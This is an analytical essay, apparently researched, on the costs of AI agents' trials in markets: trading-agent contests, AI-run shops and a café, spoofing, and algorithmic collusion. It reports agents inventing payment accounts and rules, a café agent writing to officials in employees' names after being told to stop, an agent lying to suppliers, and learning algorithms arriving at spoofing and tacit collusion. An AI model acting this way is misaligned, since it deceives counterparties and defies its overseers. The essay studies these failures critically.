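Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already contracted to buy, so some of the loss was still growing after the company had recognized its mistake. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in all of 2021, according to the company's annual results.

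Of these four incidents, Zillow Offers comes closest to a deliberate trial. It started with small pilots (Fortune, 2022), which were probably exploration, and Barton said on closing it that the company had "learned a tremendous amount". But a company buying mainly to test its forecasts would have held purchases steady until enough homes had sold to judge them. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow's revenue from home sales was over six times that of a year earlier, and it was buying three times as many homes as it sold. By then it was exploiting its model, buying each home because it expected to make money on it. The model turned out to be wrong, and the large losses arose at this stage.

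### Do these incidents count against exploration?

These incidents are weak evidence that agents which learn by trial and error are dangerous, because in none of the large losses was the software acting in order to learn. Power Peg would have sent the same orders however much money Knight was losing, and the selling program in the flash crash ignored prices. A learning algorithm that received those results as feedback might have changed its behavior.

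In several of these cases, more testing might have prevented the loss. The SEC thought that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing count. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. Both firms could have run these tests without real money, so their losses don't justify exploring in a live market. Zillow, however, needed real sales to find out whether its forecasts were right. It would have lost less if it had stayed at pilot scale for longer.

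This list contains no failed trials, but we can't infer from it that deliberate trials are safe or how often they go badly. Regulators investigate failures that disrupt markets, and listed companies have to disclose large losses. But a shop that loses $60 on a price test leaves no public record, and a trading firm that loses a few million dollars on an experiment has little reason to describe it.

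The way the losses grew does carry over to AI agents. The total loss is the average loss per minute multiplied by the number of minutes until somebody stops the trading, whatever the reason for the trades.

| Incident | Time | Average loss per minute | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | $10 million | $460 million |
| Citigroup | 14 minutes | $3.5 million | $48 million |
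| Zillow's homes division | All of 2021 | $1,700 | $881 million |

Speed made Knight's loss possible, but Zillow lost nearly twice as much, thousands of times more slowly, because its mistakes took months to become visible. An agent that tests prices or orders from suppliers is more like Zillow. It can lose a lot of money without trading fast if it can repeat or enlarge a trial before the first results are in.

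Late detection may be a bigger problem for an exploring agent than it was for Knight. The 212 customer orders fixed how many shares SMARS should have traded, so comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have exposed the fault. An agent that decides for itself what to buy has no customer order to compare with. At Citigroup, staff facing hundreds of alerts failed to connect a falling market with their own bank's order. People watching an agent that they expect to experiment might assume that strange orders are experiments and wait longer before stepping in.

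The flash crash of 2010 illustrates a further risk, that programs react to one another. Agents that run on the same language model might respond to a price fall in the same way and at the same time, and a broker with millions of customers could be running many of them. That is a reason for caution, but the crash involved much simpler programs and one very large seller, so it is not evidence of how likely language-model agents are to react together, or of whether their mostly small orders would matter if they did.

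The main difference is that a deployer can decide in advance how much to risk on a trial, whereas Knight never decided to risk anything on Power Peg. Deciding in advance helps only if something enforces the limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it ended the morning with positions worth more than $6 billion.

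## What language-model trading agents have lost, and what the losses taught

People often call a trading loss the price of a lesson, but that is fair only if somebody learns something useful from it that they couldn't have learned for less money. The $60 that a price test might cost the mug shop can fairly be called the price of a lesson.

Since October 2025, several groups have let language models trade in live markets and published the results. Most of the agents lost money. The groups learned a fair amount about faults in their own software but very little about whether a model can trade well.

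### Contests with $10,000 per model

The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 began on 18 October 2025. Six models received $10,000 each and traded for 17 days without human help. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency, never expire, and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with leverage, here up to 20 times. As Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains, every two to three minutes each model received recent prices, some standard indicators and the state of its account, but no news, and then decided whether to open, hold or close a position and how much to stake.

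In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per coin and held it for almost 16 hours, until the price reached a target of $111,000. The trade made about $1,840 before fees. Just before the sale, Claude's three positions totaled $91,000 and its account was worth $12,300, so a fall of about 13% in all three would have wiped out the account.

Only two of the six models made money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while Claude lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. The six together lost about $16,800 of their $60,000.

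A week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often. In about 10% of the simulations, random trading did as well as the best model had by that point. By the end, none of the models had done better than chance.

In late November 2025 Nof1 ran another round, with eight models and tokens that track US technology stocks. Nof1 gave each model $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, $320,000 in all. One contest required strict loss limits, one showed the models their rivals' results, one allowed more leverage, and one added no conditions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the accounts lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% in the contest where it could see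 its rivals' results and 12% across all four. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had won the first season with only 43 trades, made 1,418 under the same prompt.

The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a similar trial in live foreign-exchange markets. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. Models that traded more often or took more risk did not reliably earn more, according to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World*.

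High leverage could explain many of Alpha Arena's losses, but models also lost money on Kalshi, where they couldn't borrow. Kalshi is a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade there for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. Each lost between 16% and 31% of its money, and together they lost about $14,400.

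These agents also had a better chance to learn than those in Alpha Arena, because their prompts included a summary of recent losing patterns to avoid and winning patterns to repeat. With this feedback, the average account lost about $41 a day in the first 34 days and about $44 a day in the remaining 23.

One of the six, an early version of Grok 4.20, was 15.5% ahead on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later its account fell 9% in under six hours when it lost several related bets at once, and it finished 20% down. Most of each model's settled bets were about the weather, so the trial mainly tested weather forecasting. From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they could choose any market. They lost only 1.1% on average there, though one never traded. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the others chose better markets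 or found better prices.

### 3,505 vaults with real money

The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compares two fleets the laboratory operated in 2026. The authors run the platform they are judging. They report heavy losses and three retractions of their own earlier results, but the remedies they favor are the kind of controls the laboratory builds, and outsiders can see only summaries of the second fleet's raw records.

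The real-money fleet traded for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March. Users put ether into 3,505 vaults, accounts in which only an agent could place ordinary trades. Every agent ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests almost entirely on attention. About every five minutes, each agent had to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Users could steer their agents with written instructions and five sliders for settings such as trade size and risk.

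The typical vault lost about half its money, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. These figures are consistent if the larger vaults did better or held a lot of ether that their agents never traded.

Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that moved its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices had stayed still, which anyone could have calculated before the launch. On about $20 million of trading, the fees came to roughly $460,000.

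The fleet also provides some evidence on whether agents that share a model will act together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. The agents didn't communicate, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume the others saw. Sharing a model probably increased the herding, though the laboratory has not separated that effect from ordinary excitement about a rising price. A market of 12 memecoins is also much easier to move than the market for Ford shares.

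### A mostly simulated fleet with leverage

The second fleet traded perpetual futures at live prices from June to August 2026, with about 100 agents active at a time. Most of its accounts held $10,000 of simulated money, and only six of the 19 users in its real-money group traded. The simulation left out slippage and some other costs and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

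Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by price volatility in the 24 hours before the agent bought or sold. The median leverage was 5 in every group. The price typically moved 0.3% an hour in the calmest group and 1.8% in the most volatile. At fivefold leverage, those moves are worth about 1.5% and 9% of the money behind the position. To keep its risk at the level of the calmest group, an agent in the most volatile group would have had to cut its leverage below 1. Instead, agents took somewhat larger positions in more volatile markets. Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

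Leverage mostly followed the users' settings. It rose by about 0.4 with each step on the five-point risk slider, and when a user specified a leverage figure in the written strategy, the agent usually stayed close to it.

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with the highest trading frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Momentum agents on lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose these settings themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the settings caused the losses, but a platform could have used it to decide which accounts to check first.

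There is no sign that agents became more careful when they worked out how far the price could move against them before liquidation. The laboratory asked for this distance in its prompts, and agents stated it in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. They then chose the same size as agents that had not stated it. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already trading aggressively, so stating it may have done no harm.

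Barton and colleagues compared each position's actual result with what it would have earned under a fixed rule that closed it after a 2% loss (a stop) or a 4% gain (a target), both set at the start. The rule would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, or about $20 on $5,000. About 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations. Even so, none of the 16 exit rules they compared would have made the fleet profitable.

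Neither fleet showed any measurable ability to predict prices well enough to profit. By late July, the leveraged fleet had lost $217,000, most of it simulated money, and it would still have lost $148,000 without fees. In one week in August, 15% of its active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favored successful traders.

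### How long an edge takes to detect

No measurable edge doesn't mean no edge. A small one can stay hidden for decades because daily returns vary so much.

Suppose an agent's returns vary by 2% a day (their standard deviation) and its true edge is 0.05% a day. Over n days, the average return will typically miss the true figure by about 2%/√n, which is called the standard error. A conventional test reports an edge only if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors away from zero, so that an agent with no edge passes only 5% of the time. For a real edge to pass 80% of the time, known as 80% power, it must be about 2.8 standard errors in size. This gives

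n = (2.8 × daily variation / daily edge)²

For this agent, n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.05)² = 112², or about 12,500 trading days. The table is based on the same 2% variation and 252 trading days a year.

| True edge per day | Expected gain over a year | Trading days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 13% | 12,500 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 29% | 3,100 | 12 |
| 0.2% | 65% | 780 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 251% | 125 | 0.5 |

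Most fund managers would be very happy with the smallest edge in this table, but an agent would need half a century of trading to prove it had that edge. An edge would have to be nearly 1.4% a day to have the same chance of being detected in a 17-day contest.

Leverage does not shorten the time an agent needs to tell its edge from luck, though Nof1 defended it partly because it "speeds up outcomes" and therefore the feedback to learn from. Fivefold leverage raises an edge of 0.05% to 0.25%, but it also raises a variation of 2% to 10%. The ratio stays the same, so the agent still needs about 12,500 days, and it is more likely to go broke before then.

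More independent bets would help. If a model buys prediction-market contracts at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time, the same calculation gives about 780 bets. The six models in *Prediction Arena* settled 700 positions in total, about 117 each, and many were related. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent that traded live on Polymarket, cites the real money used up by every exploratory bet as a reason not to train by trial and error there.

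Running more copies of an agent helps much less, because they all trade in the same market on the same days. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as separate evidence made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so they had only about a sixth as much evidence as the same number of independent positions would have given them. Luck also separated agents that should have performed alike. When the laboratory shifted an identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes, a loss of $88 became a gain of $21. Agents that did well in one period were no more likely than others to do well in the next, so a deployer would have gained nothing by keeping only the winners.

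Replaying past markets allows many more runs, although a model may remember what happened in them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 runs over three periods of the US stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run showed a significant edge after adjusting for market movements and investment style. That alone would be weak evidence, given the numbers above, but the agents' decisions also did no better than the same decisions applied to random stocks from the same sector on the same day.

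*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account's lead averaged about 0.14% a day over 118 trading days. If the gap between the two varied by 2% a day, confirming an edge of that size would take about 1,700 days. The account also had a deeper fall than the fund during the period. It ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the language models, so its results are weak evidence of how well the models trade.

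Better models may have a larger edge, which would take less time to detect. Doug Clinton, whose firm has a fund driven by language models, told Bloomberg that models tend to predict company earnings better with each release. His best result was from ChatGPT in late 2025, which was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. But when DX Research Group replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three leading models in June 2026, it found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Rapid improvement also makes long trials less useful, because a model will be more than two years old by the time a deployer has collected 780 days of results from it. Newer versions have already replaced most of the models in these contests.

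Public results may understate how well language models can trade. Jim Moran, who follows 11 language-model trading contests on the blog Flat Circle, found that the median model made a profit in only two. But he points out that these agents lack the research and fast execution of a good hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at one such fund, expects that anyone whose agent does find an edge will keep quiet about it. Both are good reasons not to rule out profitable trading by language models, but neither helps a deployer tell whether their own agent has an edge.

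### What the trials did teach

Faults in the software around a model are much easier to find than a small trading advantage. In early versions of Alpha Arena, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even when notes explained it, and mistook rising prices for falling ones. The error went away when Nof1 reversed the list. Nof1 also found that the agents traded so often that fees dominated their results, so it rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades and to require a plan for closing each one.

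DX Research Group revised its prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the real-money launch, as Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. At one point, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with rules they had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". That share fell to 3% after the group removed legal-sounding wording and told the agents that past decisions were not precedents. In another test, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours when the game was about to eliminate a token, because they saw the price crash and missed that holders would receive compensation. The group fixed this by explaining the payment before the crash.

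The laboratory learned these lessons in a test environment, so users lost no money. Invented claims continued when the trading involved real money. They appeared in 13.3% of trades early on and in 6.1% three weeks later, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Finding such a common fault doesn't require thousands of accounts. At the earlier rate, someone who reads 21 randomly chosen trades has a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented claim.

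Much of what the laboratory learned about risk came from the fleet that used mostly simulated money. That includes its findings on the fixed leverage, the cluster of liquidations and the benefit of stops. The laboratory also found a fault that a deployer would want to know about before trading with real money. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions lacked their protective orders because the software had hit a quota and did not try again.

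The agents seem to have learned little. Those in Alpha Arena's first season saw their current positions and total return but not their earlier decisions, so they had no record of mistakes to study. Agents in the leveraged fleet could keep notes, but those that did so more often tended to earn less. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

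For the organizers, the lessons may well have been worth the money. Nof1's first season lost less than $17,000, and the company raised $15 million in May 2026. It also learned its product's limits. Its founder, Jay Azhang, said of simply giving a language model money and letting it trade, "that's not a thing yet". DX Research Group has used records of 41,203 turns to train a new model, and reports an early improvement on an internal test.

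The users of the 3,505 vaults supplied the money, while the laboratory kept the detailed records. They knew that the event was experimental, and they could withdraw any ether their agents had not spent. They could also change their instructions, and those who wrote specific ones, such as when to sell, made a profit about four times as often as those who just asked the agent to win. Users chose which kind to write, so this may partly reflect differences between the users themselves. But the model and the main prompt stayed the same for all 21 days, even if a vault lost half its money in the first week.

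## Costs that fall on customers, suppliers and other traders

People who put money into a trading agent know they might lose it, but the agent's trials can also harm people who did not invest. The external cost of a trial is the money, time or fair treatment that anyone other than the deployer loses because of it. Economists usually apply the term only to losses by people outside a deal, but here it also covers the counterparty's losses.

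Many losses to a counterparty are ordinary market risk. If an agent sells shares and the price falls the next day, the buyer accepted that possibility by trading. A customer who pays $12 for a mug during a price test has paid $2 more than the day before, but saw the price and could have walked out. (Sellers whose software keeps prices high across a whole market do more harm, because walking out doesn't help.)

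Suppose the shop's agent asks a supplier to quote for 1,000 mugs to see how low the supplier will go, with no intention of buying. The supplier might spend an afternoon on the quote, and would probably have refused if it had known there was no order. The supplier has become the subject of an experiment, because it is giving up time for someone else's test without having agreed to do so. Unlike the customer's extra $2, which goes to the shop, the supplier's lost time is not a gain for anyone.

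### Project Vend, a shop among colleagues

In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Hardly any cost could reach outsiders in the first phase, because the customers were Anthropic's own staff, Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

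The shop bore most of the losses, and its customers often benefited. They talked the agent into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which was the clearest risk to them.

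By the end of the year, loss-making weeks had become rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits newer models, a display of what each item had cost, and a rule that the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the first agent's improvement doesn't explain all of the recovery.

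The more profitable agent still made plans that could have hurt people. It offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It was also ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Staff stopped both plans, and a person had to approve every purchase. But reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a machine in their newsroom, persuaded the agent to give away goods and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

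By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the office vending machine much better than the company's AI agent, he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. But around the same time, another of the company's agents struggled with simultaneous requests from about 25 journalists. It recorded purchases it had never made, then ordered everything the night before the event.

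### A shop and a café that deal with strangers

Andon Labs' next two businesses had real suppliers and walk-in customers. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the task of making a profit. After about four months, about $62,000 was left, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000 but had spent about $26,000 on running the AI, in addition to the cost of the products. By mid-September the balance was about $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

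The agent asked $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios. High prices do no harm to visitors who can see them and leave, but at first the shop had no price tags, so people had to ask by telephone. The founders wanted customers to talk to the agent, according to the Shop! Association, a trade group relaying a *New York Times* report. Schäfer, drawing on *Der Spiegel*, attributes the idea to the agent and adds that the staff eventually put up price tags against its instructions. Even then, SFGate's reporter had to buy a soda by telephone while a human clerk stood there.

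The Stockholm café opened in mid-April and lost money faster. Its agent, Mona, ran first on Google's Gemini and later on OpenAI's GPT 5.5. It started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and had 18,486 kronor left at one point in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. The café was still unprofitable in November. On most days customers made fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

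Those accounts leave out the trouble the café caused other people. In its first two weeks, the agent missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. One emergency delivery at 5 a.m. brought a barista in on his day off. When the agent noticed a mistake, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in an Andon Labs employee's name and, after being told to stop, did so again in another colleague's name.

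One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 codes, each good for a coffee. In June the café had only about $1,700 left, so anyone holding unused codes was relying on Andon Labs to put in more money. When a deployer runs out of money, whoever it owes bears part of the loss.

The agent was not experimenting when it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed many of the ordering mistakes on the agent's limited memory, which is also why Lobstar Wilde lost track of its wallet. The lab, however, opened the café to find out how such agents fail, so a supplier who received an "EMERGENCY" email was helping to produce the lab's results.

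### Time taken from people who never agreed

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, considers such experiments unethical because they "steal time from people" who have not opted in (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Willison wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others.

A greeting tells the café's customers that an AI runs the place, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026), and they can get coffee elsewhere. The job advertisement for staff began by telling applicants that an AI was hiring. Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay. When the San Francisco agent recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at the lab reviewed the decision (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). But staff who agreed to work for an AI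 didn't agree to everything it does, and the café's agent messages baristas outside working hours. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, found it more of a micromanager after the change of model, which he thought the lab had made to compare how the two models run a business.

The suppliers, the police and the licensing office had no such choice. A defender of these trials could reply that firms have always experimented on the public without asking for consent. New café owners order the wrong things, shops raise prices to see what happens, and many people send the authorities poor drawings. A wholesaler also earns money from the café's orders, and can charge for late changes or drop a troublesome customer.

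The reply works for visible prices and fairly well for suppliers, but poorly for public offices. The police can't turn away an applicant for being tiresome, and other applicants may wait longer. Scale also matters, because an agent can send a tenth careless email almost as easily as the first, while a human owner has to spend time writing each one. Fifty such emails that each take a supplier ten minutes add up to about one working day. That is minor for one café, but not for thousands of businesses run the same way. A spending cap wouldn't help much, because emails cost the deployer almost nothing.

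The purpose of a trial also matters. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop except marketing for Andon Labs. That seems too harsh, since the trials have exposed faults, such as forgotten orders, that other deployers can now look for. But the lab might have found many of the same faults with a pretend wholesaler, like the one used in the first phase of Project Vend.

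Willison's remedy would be fairly cheap for Andon Market, which was already spending over $200 a day on AI. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the shop's agent, reports that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. If 40 of them involve a message to an outsider and each message takes 30 seconds to check, approval would take 20 minutes a day. But people who approve a stream of routine messages may stop reading them, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through hundreds of warnings.

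### Bargaining through agents of unequal ability

In the shop and the café, outsiders could see most of the costs they bore. A bad price can be harder to notice, especially when agents negotiate for both sides. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking with the employees first. One man ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

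Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one run, in which everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't learn of this comparison until the end. The deals from the mixed runs were never carried out, so nobody lost real money to a stronger agent.

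For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer got the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus scored 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If each had flipped a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The runs also gave people different items, so someone might reasonably prefer a run with worse prices. But these participants had seen the results of all four runs,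 while people in a real market see only one and would have less to compare.

Haggling has always favored the better bargainer, and a buyer who pays $38 for a $65 bicycle hasn't necessarily wronged anyone. But when agents bargain, the person who loses out may not know the agents were mismatched, or be able to correct it. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for sellers' asking prices. Anthropic kept the unequal runs hypothetical so that it could study the disadvantage without imposing it on anyone.

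*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated with Walmart suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. DeWitt worked for Walmart, so this is largely the buyer's account. Waiting longer for payment costs suppliers money, but they accepted those terms in a negotiation they could refuse. The chatbot also worked within terms that Walmart had set.

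A language model told only to make money may be less scrupulous. Brooks reports that in a simulated vending business, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal and promised customers refunds that it never paid. Lying to real suppliers in this way would go beyond hard bargaining, because they would be cutting their prices to match offers that didn't exist.

### When a test order becomes market manipulation

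Financial markets have stricter rules about false offers, because traders watch one another's orders and respond to them. In the United States, a trader may generally place an order partly to see how others react, if they are willing to have it filled. They may also cancel it later, as traders constantly do when prices change. But in futures markets, US law forbids "spoofing", which means making an offer while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept. Authorities also pursue spoofing in shares under broader rules against manipulation and fraud.

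Suppose a share is on offer at $10.02 and an agent wants to buy 1,000. It first places an order to sell 50,000 at $10.05, which it plans to cancel. The price is slightly above the market, so nobody is likely to take it. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The agent then buys its 1,000 shares at $9.97, saving $50 at the sellers' expense, and cancels the large order. The sellers had accepted the risk that the price might fall, but not the risk that somebody would fake the supply.

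US spoofing cases depend on proof of intent. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, whose software had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. The programmer who wrote the software testified about what Coscia had asked for. Under European and British rules, an order that sends a misleading signal can count as manipulation even without proof of intent. A 2016 EU regulation lists "ping orders", small orders sent to discover hidden ones, among the practices that may point to manipulation. A trader who explores the market with such orders may therefore have to give a legitimate reason.

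A learning algorithm can learn to spoof on its own. If it sometimes places and cancels large orders at random, its records will show that it bought at lower prices just after placing a large sell order, so it will place such orders more often. The records track profits but not whether they came from deception.

In Mizuta's *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020), a program in a simulated market kept and varied its most profitable strategies until it arrived at manipulation, although its designer had given it no knowledge of the practice. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), worked out when a learning market maker would manipulate prices and concluded from Nasdaq data that real conditions could favor it. Both results come from models, so they show that the pursuit of profit can lead an agent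 to manipulate a market, but not how often deployed agents do so.

To spoof, an agent also needs to place orders large enough for other traders to notice and have permission to cancel them. An order for $200 of Ford stock is too small. Many small agents together might have enough influence. In one case, 1,544 trading vaults bought the same token within an hour, but this wasn't spoofing because the purchases were real.

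If an agent discovered the tactic by itself, a US prosecutor could struggle to show that anyone intended it. The Singapore court faced a similar problem in Quoine's case when it had to establish the knowledge behind a program's actions, and it looked at what the programmer knew. A deployer who saw the pattern in the order records and left the agent running would have a much weaker defense.

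## What counts as collusion, and how learning algorithms arrive at high prices

In many simulations, learning algorithms have raised prices across a whole market without being told to and without deceiving anyone. Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. The answer affects how long the high prices are likely to last and whether the law can do anything about them.

### High prices, tacit collusion and unlawful agreements

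A supracompetitive price is one above the level that independent competition would produce. Economists usually take that level to be the Nash equilibrium, where no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. The term applies however the price came about, so it includes cases where two shops both charge too much simply because they have misjudged their customers.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish undercutting. The punishment is usually a price war, in which everyone charges less for a while.

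An unlawful agreement is an understanding between competitors to fix prices. If the owners of two shops agree over lunch to charge $14 for a mug, they break the law in the United States and the European Union, even if one of them cheats the next day and the price never rises. If the owners never talk, and each keeps the price at $14 because they fear a price war, they generally break no law, even though their customers pay just as much.

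### A price war between two kiosks

Suppose two kiosks in a station sell similar drinks that cost them $1 a bottle. About 1,000 possible customers pass each day, and each kiosk charges either $1.47 or $1.93. The table shows one kiosk's daily profit, using figures from *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) scaled up to 1,000 customers.

| This kiosk's price | Profit if the other charges $1.47 | Profit if the other charges $1.93 |
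|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $223 | $368 |
| $1.93 | $118 | $338 |

On any single day, a kiosk earns more by charging the lower price, whatever the other kiosk does. If the kiosks competed for only one day, each would charge $1.47 and earn $223, although each could have earned $338 if both had charged the higher price.

But they compete every day. Suppose each charges $1.93 if both charged the same price the day before, and $1.47 if their prices differed. A kiosk that undercuts the other gains $30 that day. The next day both charge $1.47, and it earns $115 less than it would have at $1.93. On the third day both return to $1.93, and the kiosk that undercut is about $85 worse off. Neither owner has a reason to undercut, and they never have to speak to each other. This works only if the owners care enough about future profit. An owner who values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 27 cents today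 would still undercut.

Now suppose one kiosk charges $1.93 every day, whatever happens. The other could undercut it and gain $30 a day indefinitely. If the second kiosk also keeps charging $1.93, it is just missing an opportunity. Someone who saw only the prices couldn't tell this apart from collusion.

### The experiment that started the debate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple algorithms could learn by trial and error to reward high prices and punish low ones. In their simulated market, two sellers with the same costs offer similar products, and each customer buys one of them or nothing. In each period, both sellers choose at the same time from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which would maximize their joint profit. The algorithms start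 with no knowledge of demand and can't communicate.

Each seller uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. An entry gives the value of charging a certain price in a certain situation, counting later profits as well as the immediate one. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 15 possible prices in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates only the entry it has just used:

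new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

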